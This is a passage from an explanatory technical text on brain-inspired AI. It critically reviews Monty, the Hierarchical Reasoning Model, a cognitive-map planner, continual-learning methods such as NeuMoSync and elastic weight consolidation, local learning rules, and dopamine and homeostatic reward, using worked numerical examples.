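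With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps, at about the same accuracy. Voting may not account for all of the reduction, because Monty stopped once any two modules were confident, however many it had, and that is likely to happen sooner with more modules. Suppose each module independently had a 20% chance of being confident after ten steps. With two modules, both would be confident 4% of the time, but with eight, at least two would be confident about 50% of the time. Switching off the votes while keeping all eight modules would show how much the voting adds.

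### Monty against vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator.

| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Rotations from training, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, with noise, everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

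The noise included random errors of about 2 mm in the sensed locations, and Monty had no noisy training data. Making every object the same blue lowered accuracy by 15 points to 73%, so colour clearly helped. But that accuracy is still impressive when guessing would score 1.3% and many household objects are boxes or cans. The rotation errors slightly understate Monty's true error, because they cover only the objects it identified correctly and, for objects it judged symmetrical, use whichever of its candidate rotations is closest to the truth.

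The team compared Monty with a conventional system, a vision transformer, which is a transformer that processes images. To make the test fairer, the team kept Monty's sensor in one place, where it could turn but not look behind the object. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of the objects, and a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. After eight views, Monty identified 88%, but its estimates of their rotation were still off by 46 degrees on average. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but couldn't learn their rotations from so few examples.

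Monty's advantage was largest when the objects were learned one at a time. It lost only a little accuracy over all 77 objects, while the transformer kept overwriting what it had learned about earlier ones. The paper attributes this to the fact that each of Monty's updates changes only one small part of memory. Monty also opens new storage for each object, so one could object that it has nothing to overwrite, but the paper points out that it ended up with only about 4 million parameters, against the transformer's 86 million.

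That doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a small separate store protects old memories. A better baseline would be a pretrained network with frozen weights that saves a description of every training view and picks the closest match. It wouldn't overwrite anything either, and it wouldn't need cortical columns.

The paper's most dramatic number is that Monty needed 528 million times less computation for training than the pretrained transformer. Nearly all of that is the cost of the 14 million photographs, which somebody pays once and everyone else can then reuse. For the transformer trained from scratch, the paper prints the ratio as "34,0000". The number of images each network processed implies that it should be 34,000. Adapting the pretrained network took a third as many passes through the data as training from scratch, so a builder who downloads one would spend about

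34,000 / 3 ≈ 11,000

times as much computation as Monty on learning these objects. That is still a huge difference, and for a small robot that has to learn new objects by itself it might be decisive. Recognition is a different matter, because Monty's cost there grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows.

These tests were much easier than working in a real kitchen. Each object sat alone in a simulator. When the policy selected the handle of a mug as the next place to look, the program moved the sensor there in one jump, whereas a robot arm would have to find a path around the mug. Monty also can't yet deal with objects that have moving parts, and it doesn't change anything in its surroundings. In the main comparisons, the transformers were trained on at most 14 images per object, without the flipped, cropped or recoloured copies that engineers normally add. Transformers do worst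 with this kind of training. A conventional network designed to estimate an object's position from depth images would be harder to beat than a general image classifier.

### The slow and fast modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Monty's modules sit side by side, but other designs stack them in levels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that higher areas of the cortex change slowly and guide lower areas that change fast. They work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Their model, HRM for short, solves puzzles and has only 27 million parameters. It has a fast module with state z_L and a slow one with state z_H:

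z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps

where x is the puzzle. The purpose of the slow module is to stop the fast one from settling down too soon. Suppose the fast state is a single number that moves halfway towards the slow state at each step. If it starts at 0 and the slow state is 8, it goes to 4, then 6, then 7, and by the tenth step it is moving by less than 0.01. Further steps would be wasted. If the slow state now changes to 12, the fast state has somewhere new to go.

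According to *Less is More* (2025), HRM takes two fast steps and one slow step, and then does the same again, which makes six in all. It then produces an answer, along with a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it starts another round from its current internal states. Each module has four layers, so in 16 rounds a signal can pass through

16 × 6 × 4 = 384 layers

even though the two modules have only eight layers of weights between them.

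Training a network that deep by ordinary backpropagation would take a lot of memory. To avoid this, HRM checks its answer and updates its weights after every round, and doesn't send errors back into earlier rounds. Within a round, errors pass only through the last step of each module. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes that the fast module has settled, but in the example above, the number has covered only three-quarters of the distance after two steps.

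HRM's headline result came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks, ahead of much larger language models of the time, which are now long out of date. They attributed the score to the hierarchy and its resemblance to the brain.

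### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran its own tests. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its claimed score on the public tasks was 41%. The drop from 41% to 32% isn't strong evidence of overfitting, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty and an overfitted model could have dropped to 10% or less.

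The ablations were worse news for the brain analogy.

| Change to HRM | Result on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Train with two rounds instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Train with eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with up to 16 rounds, but answer after one | Over 15 points higher than training with one |
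| Train only on examples from the tasks in the test | 31% instead of 41% |

The ordinary transformer came within 5 points of HRM without any tuning of its settings and with less computation, so even that gap may not be due to the hierarchy. With a single round, there was no gap. Most of the benefit came from going over an answer repeatedly, especially during training.

Wang and colleagues had also compared HRM with a transformer, and HRM more than doubled the transformer's score. But HRM added both the hierarchy and the repeated rounds. In ARC Prize's tests, the rounds alone were enough to double the score. This shows why a matched baseline has to lack only the borrowed feature.

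The last row of the table concerns a different weakness. When HRM answers, it gets the new grid and the task's identification number, but not the task's example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule goes with each number, so it can't attempt a task whose number it hasn't trained on. HRM therefore learns the test puzzles one by one more than it learns to solve puzzles in general. This wasn't cheating, since the answers it had to produce were never in the training data. Its developers told ARC Prize that earlier versions could read the examples directly and did well on larger datasets of this kind, but that identification numbers worked much better on the small official dataset. That is a reasonable explanation for using the numbers, but it isn't evidence that the hierarchy helps.

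Other researchers reached similar conclusions using Sudoku. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers. The result was about as accurate as the two-module version. They improved both versions by stopping the model when its own score indicated that it had finished. The original code used that score only in training, so in testing the model sometimes continued past a correct solution and spoiled it. Accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 55% to above 90%, far more than anyone has gained from the hierarchy. ARC Prize saw much smaller effects from changing the number of rounds at test time, perhaps because its puzzles need fewer steps.

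*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recurrence is necessary for Sudoku, but one of its comparison models beat HRM, so the hierarchy again had no clear benefit. *Mela* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More*, also scores higher than HRM on the same benchmarks. It nevertheless brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience because of concerns about how well the tiny model scales up.

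The remaining analogy is therefore mainly recurrence, which brains have but engineers already used. ARC Prize points out that an earlier conventional design, the Universal Transformer, also repeated its computation and learned when to stop. The training shortcut isn't especially brain-like either. Ge and colleagues argue that it closely resembles how engineers train image generators.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's activity with that of mouse cortex. In both, the higher level's activity varied in more independent ways than the lower level's, 3.0 times as many in HRM and about 2.25 times as many in mice. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. HRM solves Sudoku about as well without its slow module, so the resemblance probably doesn't explain the model's success.

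None of this rules out slow and fast levels for robots. The case for putting quick reflexes under a slower planner is that a walking robot has to react to some things before the planner has finished. The fast module in the Sudoku model never has to, because the grid doesn't change while the model is running.

### A planner that samples from a map

Place cells are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each normally fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat rests before heading for a familiar goal, these cells can fire in sequences that trace a route there. The routes vary even between the same two points, and they are rarely straight. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that works in a similar way.

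The planner stores a cognitive map, in which situations that are a few actions apart lie close together. A learned matrix Q turns each observation o into a position on the map, s = Qo, usually a list of about 1,000 numbers. A second matrix V gives the shift that each action a causes, so the planner can predict the next position without moving:

s_next = s + Va

A third matrix W works in the opposite direction. It takes the difference between the goal s* and the current position, and gives every action a score:

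scores = W(s* − s) + noise

The planner rules out actions that are impossible in the current situation, picks the remaining action with the highest score, moves to the predicted position and repeats. It learns the matrices while exploring, using simple local rules instead of backpropagation.

Suppose the goal on a street map is three blocks east and one block north. Without noise, "east" scores 3, "north" 1, "south" −1 and "west" −3, so the planner goes east. If a wall blocks that way, it goes north. Noise sometimes gives north the highest score even without a wall, which produces a different route. The planner then recalculates the scores from its new position, so it still heads for the goal after an odd step. Running it 40 times gives up to 40 routes, and the agent can choose the one that best suits some other need, such as avoiding a busy street. A new goal only changes s*, so the planner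 doesn't have to train again.

In the first test, the simulated animal explored a square arena but never entered one quarter of it. The planner still generated routes through that quarter. The researchers had made this easier by calculating the map of the whole arena from a formula, including the part the animal hadn't visited. The animal had to learn only W, and what it learned elsewhere applied in the unvisited quarter because a step east shifts the map position in much the same way everywhere.

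In the second test, the planner looked for short paths through random networks of 32 to 160 points. Its paths were close to the shortest possible in small networks and slightly worse in large ones. Three standard search algorithms always found the shortest paths, but they visited many more points and had to search again for each new goal.

Counting visited points flatters the planner, however. For the comparison the team used maps with 5,000 numbers per position. A network of 160 points, if it is as dense as the small one, has about 560 possible moves, so scoring all of them takes

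560 × 5,000 = 2.8 million

multiplications for every step. An ordinary search could examine every connection in such a network with far fewer operations. The planner would become attractive on a chip that performs all those multiplications at once inside its memory, which is the hardware that Lin and colleagues have in mind.

### Reusing parts of a plan

Only the third test involves reusable parts. The planner receives a black silhouette on a 10-by-10 pixel grid and has to take it apart into small blocks shaped like bars and corners, with no pixels left over. It was trained on 18,000 silhouettes made of five blocks and then tested on silhouettes made of eight. Lin and colleagues report near-perfect success with only a few attempts per silhouette. The planner did better than random removal, a noiseless version of itself, reinforcement learning and a planner that simulates several moves ahead,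 particularly when each method had fewer than 20 attempts.

The planner could also use the same map to build silhouettes without new training, because adding a block shifts the position on the map in the opposite direction from removing it. This is a benefit of composing states from parts. A system that stored each silhouette as a separate item would have no information about a new one.

But the designers supplied much of the skill. The map in this test is simply the picture itself, and W ends up recording which pixels each block covers. The researchers then added a rule that favours blocks with many exposed sides. Take a bar three pixels long that sticks out from a silhouette. Its end pixel has three empty neighbours and the other two pixels have two each, so it scores

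3 + 2 + 2 = 7

while the same bar in the middle of a solid area scores 0. Removing exposed blocks first is good advice, because there are fewer ways to cover pixels that stick out. The paper says that performance is decent without this rule and substantially better with it. To find out what the learned map contributes, one could write the rule directly as a few lines of code, add the same noise and compare.

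The rival planner was also at a disadvantage because it looked only five moves ahead, to match the five-block training examples, although the test silhouettes needed eight. These silhouettes have at most 24 black pixels, so a conventional puzzle-solving program could try the possibilities systematically, though the paper rightly says that this kind of puzzle becomes extremely hard as it grows.

The planner's other limits are easier to see on the street map. If the goal lies behind a U-shaped wall, the highest-scoring moves lead the planner into the U and keep it there. Adding more noise can get it out but makes its routes less reliable. Lin and colleagues suggest using several maps at different levels of detail. This would bring back a hierarchy, with a better justification than there was for the one in HRM.

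Some coverage of the work made the energy savings sound more certain than they are. Cohen points out in *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* that the 20 watts in the story are what a human brain uses, and that nobody reported measuring the planner's power use. Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps* adds that the researchers don't intend the planner to rival large language models. It is still worth trying for a small robot that often gets new goals in a familiar building.

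### When modules help and what they cost

Modules save the most work when the same problem recurs. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) describes a planner that detects repeated pieces of a map, plans once for each kind of piece and reuses the result. In a hotel with 200 identical rooms, a cleaning robot could plan its route through one room and reuse it in the other 199. If a room turns out to be different, the planner goes back to planning without modules, which is slower but doesn't depend on the rooms being alike.

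Modules also help when parts of an agent have to change at different times. Monty can learn a new object without altering its models of old ones. In principle, a builder could add a touch sensor by writing a module that sends the standard message, and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Leadholm and colleagues designed voting to work between different senses, but they haven't yet demonstrated it.

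The drawback of a standard message is that it leaves things out. Monty's sensor modules reduce 4,096 pixels to about a dozen numbers, which are enough to describe a curved red surface but not to read the label on it. Monty couldn't distinguish two soup cans of the same size and colour, even if one was labelled "tomato" and the other "lentil", and it couldn't learn to, because nothing it learns changes its sensor modules. A conventional network trained from the pixels to the answer could learn to use the lettering, because errors in the answer would change how its first layers process the image.

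HRM avoids this problem because its two modules train together and develop their own signals. But nothing forces the modules to perform separate functions, and the ablations suggest that separating them contributed little. A builder who wants modules that can be swapped or inspected has to constrain the signals between them in some way, which can reduce performance. Zhang, Lin and Lu's four-legged robot, for example, followed commands slightly less well when its legs and its coordinator exchanged fewer messages.

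The same question applies to the shoebox-sized robot, whose leg processors have to report to the central policy when the reflex fires. The simplest message is a single bit, meaning "this foot hit something". It is easy to test, and any new leg could send it. But it doesn't include how hard the foot hit, which the policy might need to distinguish the edge of a carpet from a wall. The team could train a second version in which each leg sends eight numbers and training determines what they mean. If that version doesn't fall less often, the single bit is enough.

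## Letting the agent keep learning

Monty learned 77 objects one after another and forgot little, because it stored each object separately. Most conventional networks keep everything in one shared set of weights. If they continue training on a changing stream of data after deployment, they lose what they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). They also get worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

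A test for forgetting can miss a loss of plasticity, and vice versa. If a robot that could walk on carpet trips on it after learning to walk on gravel, it has forgotten. It has lost plasticity if it needs twice as long as an untrained copy to learn its fiftieth floor, even if it still walks well on the other 49.

Forgetting is easy to explain. Suppose one weight should be 1 for carpet and 3 for gravel. While the robot trains on gravel, the loss measures only its performance on gravel, so gradient descent moves the weight to 3. Nobody has a complete explanation for loss of plasticity.

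### How networks lose the ability to learn

The best-known evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which turned a large photo collection into thousands of small tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks stayed equally hard, so falling scores meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse.

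The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot with proximal policy optimisation, the method that FlyGM used. They changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, and the robot adapted worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, its walking collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode. A learning agent changes its own data, because its sensor readings change as it starts to walk differently.

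Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active, and the rest had become more alike. Penalising large weights helped in many cases. Some standard tools, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

These networks were small and had nothing to do with language. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, in blocks of 5 billion tokens. After each round they taught Vietnamese to a copy of the model and measured how quickly its errors fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn. The number of blocks before this began was roughly

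T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the problem by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is three times the size of the largest model they tested. The effect was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it, so it was nothing like the ant's collapse. Robot builders have more reason to worry, because small networks lose plasticity first and a cheap processor can only run a small network.

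### Renewing units that do little

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a recycling step to ordinary training. For each hidden unit, the program keeps a running average of its usefulness:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Every so often, the program gives the unit with the lowest average new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit can't disturb what the network already does. A new unit starts with a usefulness of zero and would be replaced next, so the program leaves it in place for a set number of updates.

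Recycling very few units is enough to preserve plasticity. In a test that added classes of images five at a time, the program replaced one of the last layer's 512 units about every 200 updates, and Dohare and colleagues found no loss of plasticity. Without recycling, the network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. The network controlling the ant also needed a slight penalty on large weights, because otherwise the results depended heavily on the settings.

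Brains also add and remove neurons, but the method is weak evidence for copying brains, because its inventors trace it to a line of AI research that began in 1959.

### Protecting and rehearsing old knowledge

Recycling keeps a network able to learn but doesn't stop it from forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is loosely based on the idea that brains make important synapses harder to change. After each task the program saves the weights θ*. During the next task, it adds a penalty to the loss:

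(λ/2) Σ F (θ − θ*)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets the overall strength. F is a weight's Fisher information. To calculate it, the program measures how steeply the log-probability of the network's outputs on the old task changes with that weight, squares the slope and averages over many examples. A high F means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change those outputs.

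Take two weights that are both 1 after carpet, and suppose gravel has the loss ½(θ − 3)² for each. With λ = 1, the total is smallest at

θ = (3 + F) / (1 + F)

A weight with F = 10 moves only to 1.18, while one with F = 0.1 moves to 2.82. The robot therefore learns to handle gravel mostly by changing weights that mattered little on carpet.

The method works less well as tasks accumulate, because fewer weights remain free to change. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which it lost a lot of plasticity. F also treats each weight separately, so it can miss two weights that matter only in combination.

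Experience replay, which DeepMind's Atari system used, is simpler. The agent mixes old examples from a buffer into each new batch. This resembles what happens during sleep, when an animal's hippocampus replays recent activity and gradually transfers memories to the cortex. Once a buffer of 4,000 examples is full, reservoir sampling adds the nth example the agent sees with probability 4,000/n, in place of a random old one, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. For language models, the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls access to old data the most reliable remedy available. The disadvantage is that the agent has more to rehearse as it learns more tasks. If it gives equal time to 99 old tasks and one new one, only 1% of its training goes to the new task.

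Another approach pairs fast and slow memories. In its simplest form, the fast network's weights θ learn normally, and a second set φ follows them at a distance:

φ ← βφ + (1 − β)θ

With β = 0.999, the slow weights still contain 37% of their old values after 1,000 updates. This is a crude version of the hippocampus and cortex, because the slow memory is just a running average of the fast one.

### How NeuMoSync controls each neuron

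NeuMoSync combines this pair of networks with something like neuromodulation. A small controller network receives the current image and a short description of every neuron in the main network, including its position and its recent activity. It returns four numbers for each neuron, here called a₁ to a₄:

w = a₁θ + a₂φ

output = f(w·z) + a₄

where z is the neuron's input. The function f leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative ones by a₃. The controller can therefore change how much a neuron relies on its fast and slow weights, how it responds to negative sums, and its baseline.

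Suppose a neuron has one input of 2, a fast weight of −0.8 and a slow weight of 0.4. If a₁ and a₂ are both 0.5, the combined weight is −0.2 and the sum is −0.4. With a₃ = 0.25 and a₄ = 0.3, the output is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. If the controller now sets a₁ to zero, only the slow weight counts, and the output rises to 0.7. When a new task began and errors jumped, the trained controller similarly reduced the influence of the fast weights sharply.

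The biological analogy is loose. A real neuromodulator reaches many neurons at once, whereas this controller gives every neuron its own signals for every image. Backpropagation trains both the controller and the main network.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues compared it with ten other methods, including continual backpropagation, elastic weight consolidation and ReDo, another way of recycling units. They tuned every method. The table gives average accuracy on the training images across each series of tasks.

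| Benchmark | What changes between tasks | NeuMoSync | Best rival in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label CIFAR-10 | Photos get new, arbitrary labels | 64.7% | 38.2% (continual backpropagation) |
| Random-label MNIST | Handwritten digits get new, arbitrary labels | 58.7% | 36.4% (continual backpropagation) |
| Shuffled CIFAR-10 | Whole classes swap labels | 92.8% | 90.1% (continual backpropagation) |
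| Permuted MNIST | Pixels move to new positions | 74.4% | 69.4% (a different activation function) |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Five new classes appear | 78.7% | 72.5% (ReDo) |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | Two new classes appear | 86.4% | 84.3% (a different activation function) |

NeuMoSync scores highest on every benchmark, but it leads by just 2 to 6 points on the four with meaningful labels. Its two large gains are on benchmarks with arbitrary labels, which a network can only memorise.

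The largest gain is also partly due to weak baselines. The other methods on that benchmark all used a network with two layers of 100 units. An ordinary vision transformer without modulation averaged 60.4%. But its accuracy fell to 47% over the last tenth of the tasks, while NeuMoSync's rose to 69%, so the modulation does seem to preserve plasticity. Performance dropped sharply when the team made the four numbers fixed properties of each neuron, but that change also stopped the image from reaching the main network through the controller. A fairer test would feed the controller's summary of the image directly into an unmodulated network.

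The slow weights probably don't work as long-term memory in these tests. A random-label CIFAR-10 task takes 3,750 updates. If the program adjusts the slow weights at every update, then by the end of a task they retain

0.999^3750 ≈ 2%

of what they held at the start. They may help by smoothing out recent changes instead.

NeuMoSync needs an additional mechanism to retain old tasks. With a replay buffer of 4,000 examples, it averaged 19% accuracy on the earlier tasks at the end of a series of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. Replay alone averaged 7%, and a method that is given the identity of the current task averaged 25%.

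The controller adds 5 to 8% to the parameters of the small networks but roughly doubles the running time. In a larger convolutional network, a forward pass took 98 milliseconds instead of 45. The parameter counts also leave out the slow weights, which need as much memory as the main network. The shoebox-sized robot has 20 milliseconds to choose each movement, so a policy that now takes 12 milliseconds would be too slow if its running time doubled.

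### Continual learning in language models

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Published results are mixed. One of the strongest comes from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, who replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only a few slots for each token. To teach it a fact, the program changes only the slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses:

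score = (slot's share of reads) × log[1,001 / (b + 1)]

where b is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text used that slot. Suppose two slots each account for 5% of the reads. If one of them appears in all 1,000 batches, its score is 0 and it stays frozen. If the other appears in only nine, its score is 0.23 and it is a good candidate for training.

After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts this way, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when the team trained all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices. The sparse method used a different optimiser from the other two, but it still forgot less when all three used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been trained and also reports minimal forgetting. The hippocampus similarly stores new memories in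 groups of neurons that overlap little, but Lin and colleagues took their scoring formula from document search.

The evidence conflicts on self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra help in its prompt, and the student does not. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave the teacher expert demonstrations and reported that one model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher feedback and reported a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, a standard method that rewards whole answers.

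*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) then tested the feedback version on four subjects in a row: maths, science, tool use and coding. It learned maths faster than GRPO, going from 33% to 56% on competition problems, but was back at 34% by the end. Its accuracy in tool use started at 49% and ended at 10%. A version whose teacher kept changing with the student collapsed almost to zero after the third subject. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category. The earlier paper had tested forgetting after only one new task, which may be why it missed the problem.

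### Learning from local signals

All of these methods use backpropagation. A synapse in a brain seems to have much less information to work with, mainly the activity of the two cells it connects and the chemicals around it. The oldest rule for learning from such signals is Donald Hebb's, from 1949, which strengthens a connection when both cells are active together:

change in w = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, and η is the learning rate. Monty does something similar when it links a feature to the place where it sensed that feature.

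Hebb's rule is unstable on its own because a stronger connection makes the receiving cell more active, which strengthens the connection again. If the input x is 1, the output y equals the weight w, and the learning rate η is 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 1.1, and after 50 updates it is 117 times as large. Designers therefore add a decay term or limit the total strength of a cell's inputs.

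Hebb's rule also takes no account of whether the result was any good. The three-factor rule adds this:

change in w = η × e × M

M is a neuromodulator signal, such as the difference between actual and expected reward. The eligibility trace e records that the synapse was recently active. It fades gradually, so the synapse can still learn when the reward is late.

Suppose the robot lifts a leg over the edge of a carpet and gets its reward three seconds later, when it has crossed. The synapse behind the lift had a trace of 1, which fades with a time constant of two seconds. The reward is 1 and the robot expected 0.2, so M = 0.8. With η = 0.1, the update is

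0.1 × e^(−3/2) × 0.8 = 0.1 × 0.22 × 0.8 ≈ 0.018

But half a second before the reward, the robot also turned its camera, for no useful reason. The synapse behind that movement has a trace of 0.78 and gains 0.062, three and a half times as much. The changes to this synapse should average out over many crossings, because the robot gets the reward whether or not it turns the camera. The need for so many crossings is one reason learning with such rules is slow.

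### The problem of distant connections

Deciding which connections deserve credit for an outcome is called credit assignment, and it is the main obstacle to learning with local rules. Take a chain in which an input x passes through weight w₁ to a hidden unit, and then through weight w₂ to the output. For the loss ½(output − target)², backpropagation gives

∂L/∂w₁ = (output − target) × w₂ × x

If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2, the output is −1. If the target is 0, the output is too low, and the derivative is (−1) × (−2) × 1 = 2, so gradient descent lowers w₁. A neuromodulator could signal to the first synapse that the output was too low, but a local rule based on the assumption that more activity means more output would raise w₁ and make the error worse. To change w₁ in the right direction, the rule also needs the sign of w₂, which is stored at another synapse.

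A network can discover such facts by trial and error. Each neuron varies its activity slightly at random, and the three-factor rule reinforces variations that came before a better result. With 1,000 neurons of similar influence, it takes about 1,000 trials for one neuron's effect to become as large as the noise from the other 999, while backpropagation calculates that effect from one example. The network can also send errors back along separate connections. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that this can work even when those connections are random and fixed, because the forward weights adapt to them.

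The agent also has to assign credit to earlier activity. E-prop, a local approximation to the forward method described earlier, keeps one eligibility trace per synapse and multiplies it by an error signal for the receiving neuron. A network of 1,000 neurons then needs at most a million traces instead of a billion stored values. E-prop saves memory by ignoring effects that pass through other neurons and come back later, so it works worst on tasks that depend on those effects.

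### Spotting trouble early

A learning agent can get worse for a long time before anyone notices. Each common failure needs its own measurement.

| Failure | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Behaviour changes gradually, even in familiar situations | Difference between the current and original agents' outputs on a fixed set of inputs |
| Runaway excitation | Activity and weights keep growing until outputs hit their limits | Average and maximum activity and weight size in each layer |
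| Interference | A new skill damages an old one | Score on every old task after each new one |
| Slow learning | New tasks take longer and longer | Updates needed to reach a fixed score, compared with a fresh copy |

Internal measurements are very easy to collect, but they aren't enough on their own. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of them reliably tracked loss of plasticity. Their 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth round. In a larger model, the average weight shrank for a while as learning got worse.

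Wang and colleagues found that self-distillation did the most damage to old tasks that were somewhat similar to the new one. Old tasks that were very similar or very different usually improved. After learning gravel, the robot should therefore be tested on grass and thick carpet as well as on smooth tiles.

The team with the shoebox-sized robot could avoid most of these problems by freezing the central policy and letting each leg adjust only the height of its reflex. A leg could use 3 centimetres on some crossings and 4 on others, then keep whichever height led to fewer caught feet. Because each leg has only one number to adjust, credit assignment is easy, and the team can check the whole range before the robot leaves the laboratory.

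## Giving the agent drives and rewards

A three-factor rule needs a reward signal, and animals generate their own with circuits that respond to things like food, pain and company. A builder copying this has to decide how the agent predicts reward and what counts as a reward.

### The temporal-difference error in the brain

The best-supported part is the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose a monkey has partly learned that a light means juice, and the light has a value of 0.6. Juice worth 1 arrives and the trial ends, so V(s′) is 0. With γ = 0.9,

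δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = 0.4

With a learning rate of 0.1, the light's value then rises to 0.64. Over many trials it approaches 1, and the formula then gives three predictions that researchers can test with recordings.

| Event after training | δ | Typical dopamine response |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on unexpectedly | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst of firing |
| The juice arrives as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
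| The juice doesn't arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing drops |

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the original monkey experiments followed this pattern. Experiments in rats provide causal evidence. A rat that knows a tone means food normally learns nothing about a lamp that comes on with the tone, because the food is no surprise. When experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the added cue anyway.

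Other findings don't fit the idea that dopamine signals a temporal-difference error. Dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a small change to the formula can explain this. Dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine supports some learning that involves no reward. These two findings are much harder to reconcile with a single error about value. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that the signal in one part of the striatum is better fit by an error that compares the reward only with what the stimulus predicted, not with the animal's other expectations. These findings don't make temporal-difference learning a worse algorithm.

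### Reward as relief from a need

The formula for δ doesn't specify where r comes from. In the homeostatic theory that Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has internal variables, each with a setpoint, and its drive D measures how far they are from those setpoints. Reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Take an agent whose energy is 60 with a setpoint of 100, and whose temperature is 10 units off target. If D is the sum of the squared distances, it starts at

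40² + 10² = 1,700

Eating 30 units of food brings energy to 90 and D to 10² + 10² = 200, so the reward is 1,500. Eating another 30 brings energy to 120, which is 20 too high, so D rises to 20² + 10² = 500 and the reward is −300.

If the designer had instead given one point per unit of food, both meals would have earned 30 points, and so would every later meal of the same size. The homeostatic agent can't keep gaining points by eating endlessly. Starving itself to get a larger reward from the next meal doesn't help either, because it loses as many points getting hungry as it wins back by eating. Without discounting, the total reward over any period equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, here 1,700 − 500 = 1,200.

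The agent can still plan ahead. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that heard a bell before each exposure to cold. It learned to shiver at the bell, which briefly pushed its temperature above the setpoint but reduced the total deviation.

The exact formula for D changes the agent's priorities. In the example above, the temperature made no difference to the value of food, because it added 100 to D both before and after the meal. If D is the square root of the sum, the first meal is worth

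√1,700 − √200 ≈ 27.1

It would be worth 30 with the temperature on target, but only 7.2 with the temperature 100 units off. An urgent need therefore makes relieving the other needs less rewarding, as Yoshida and colleagues say it does in animals.

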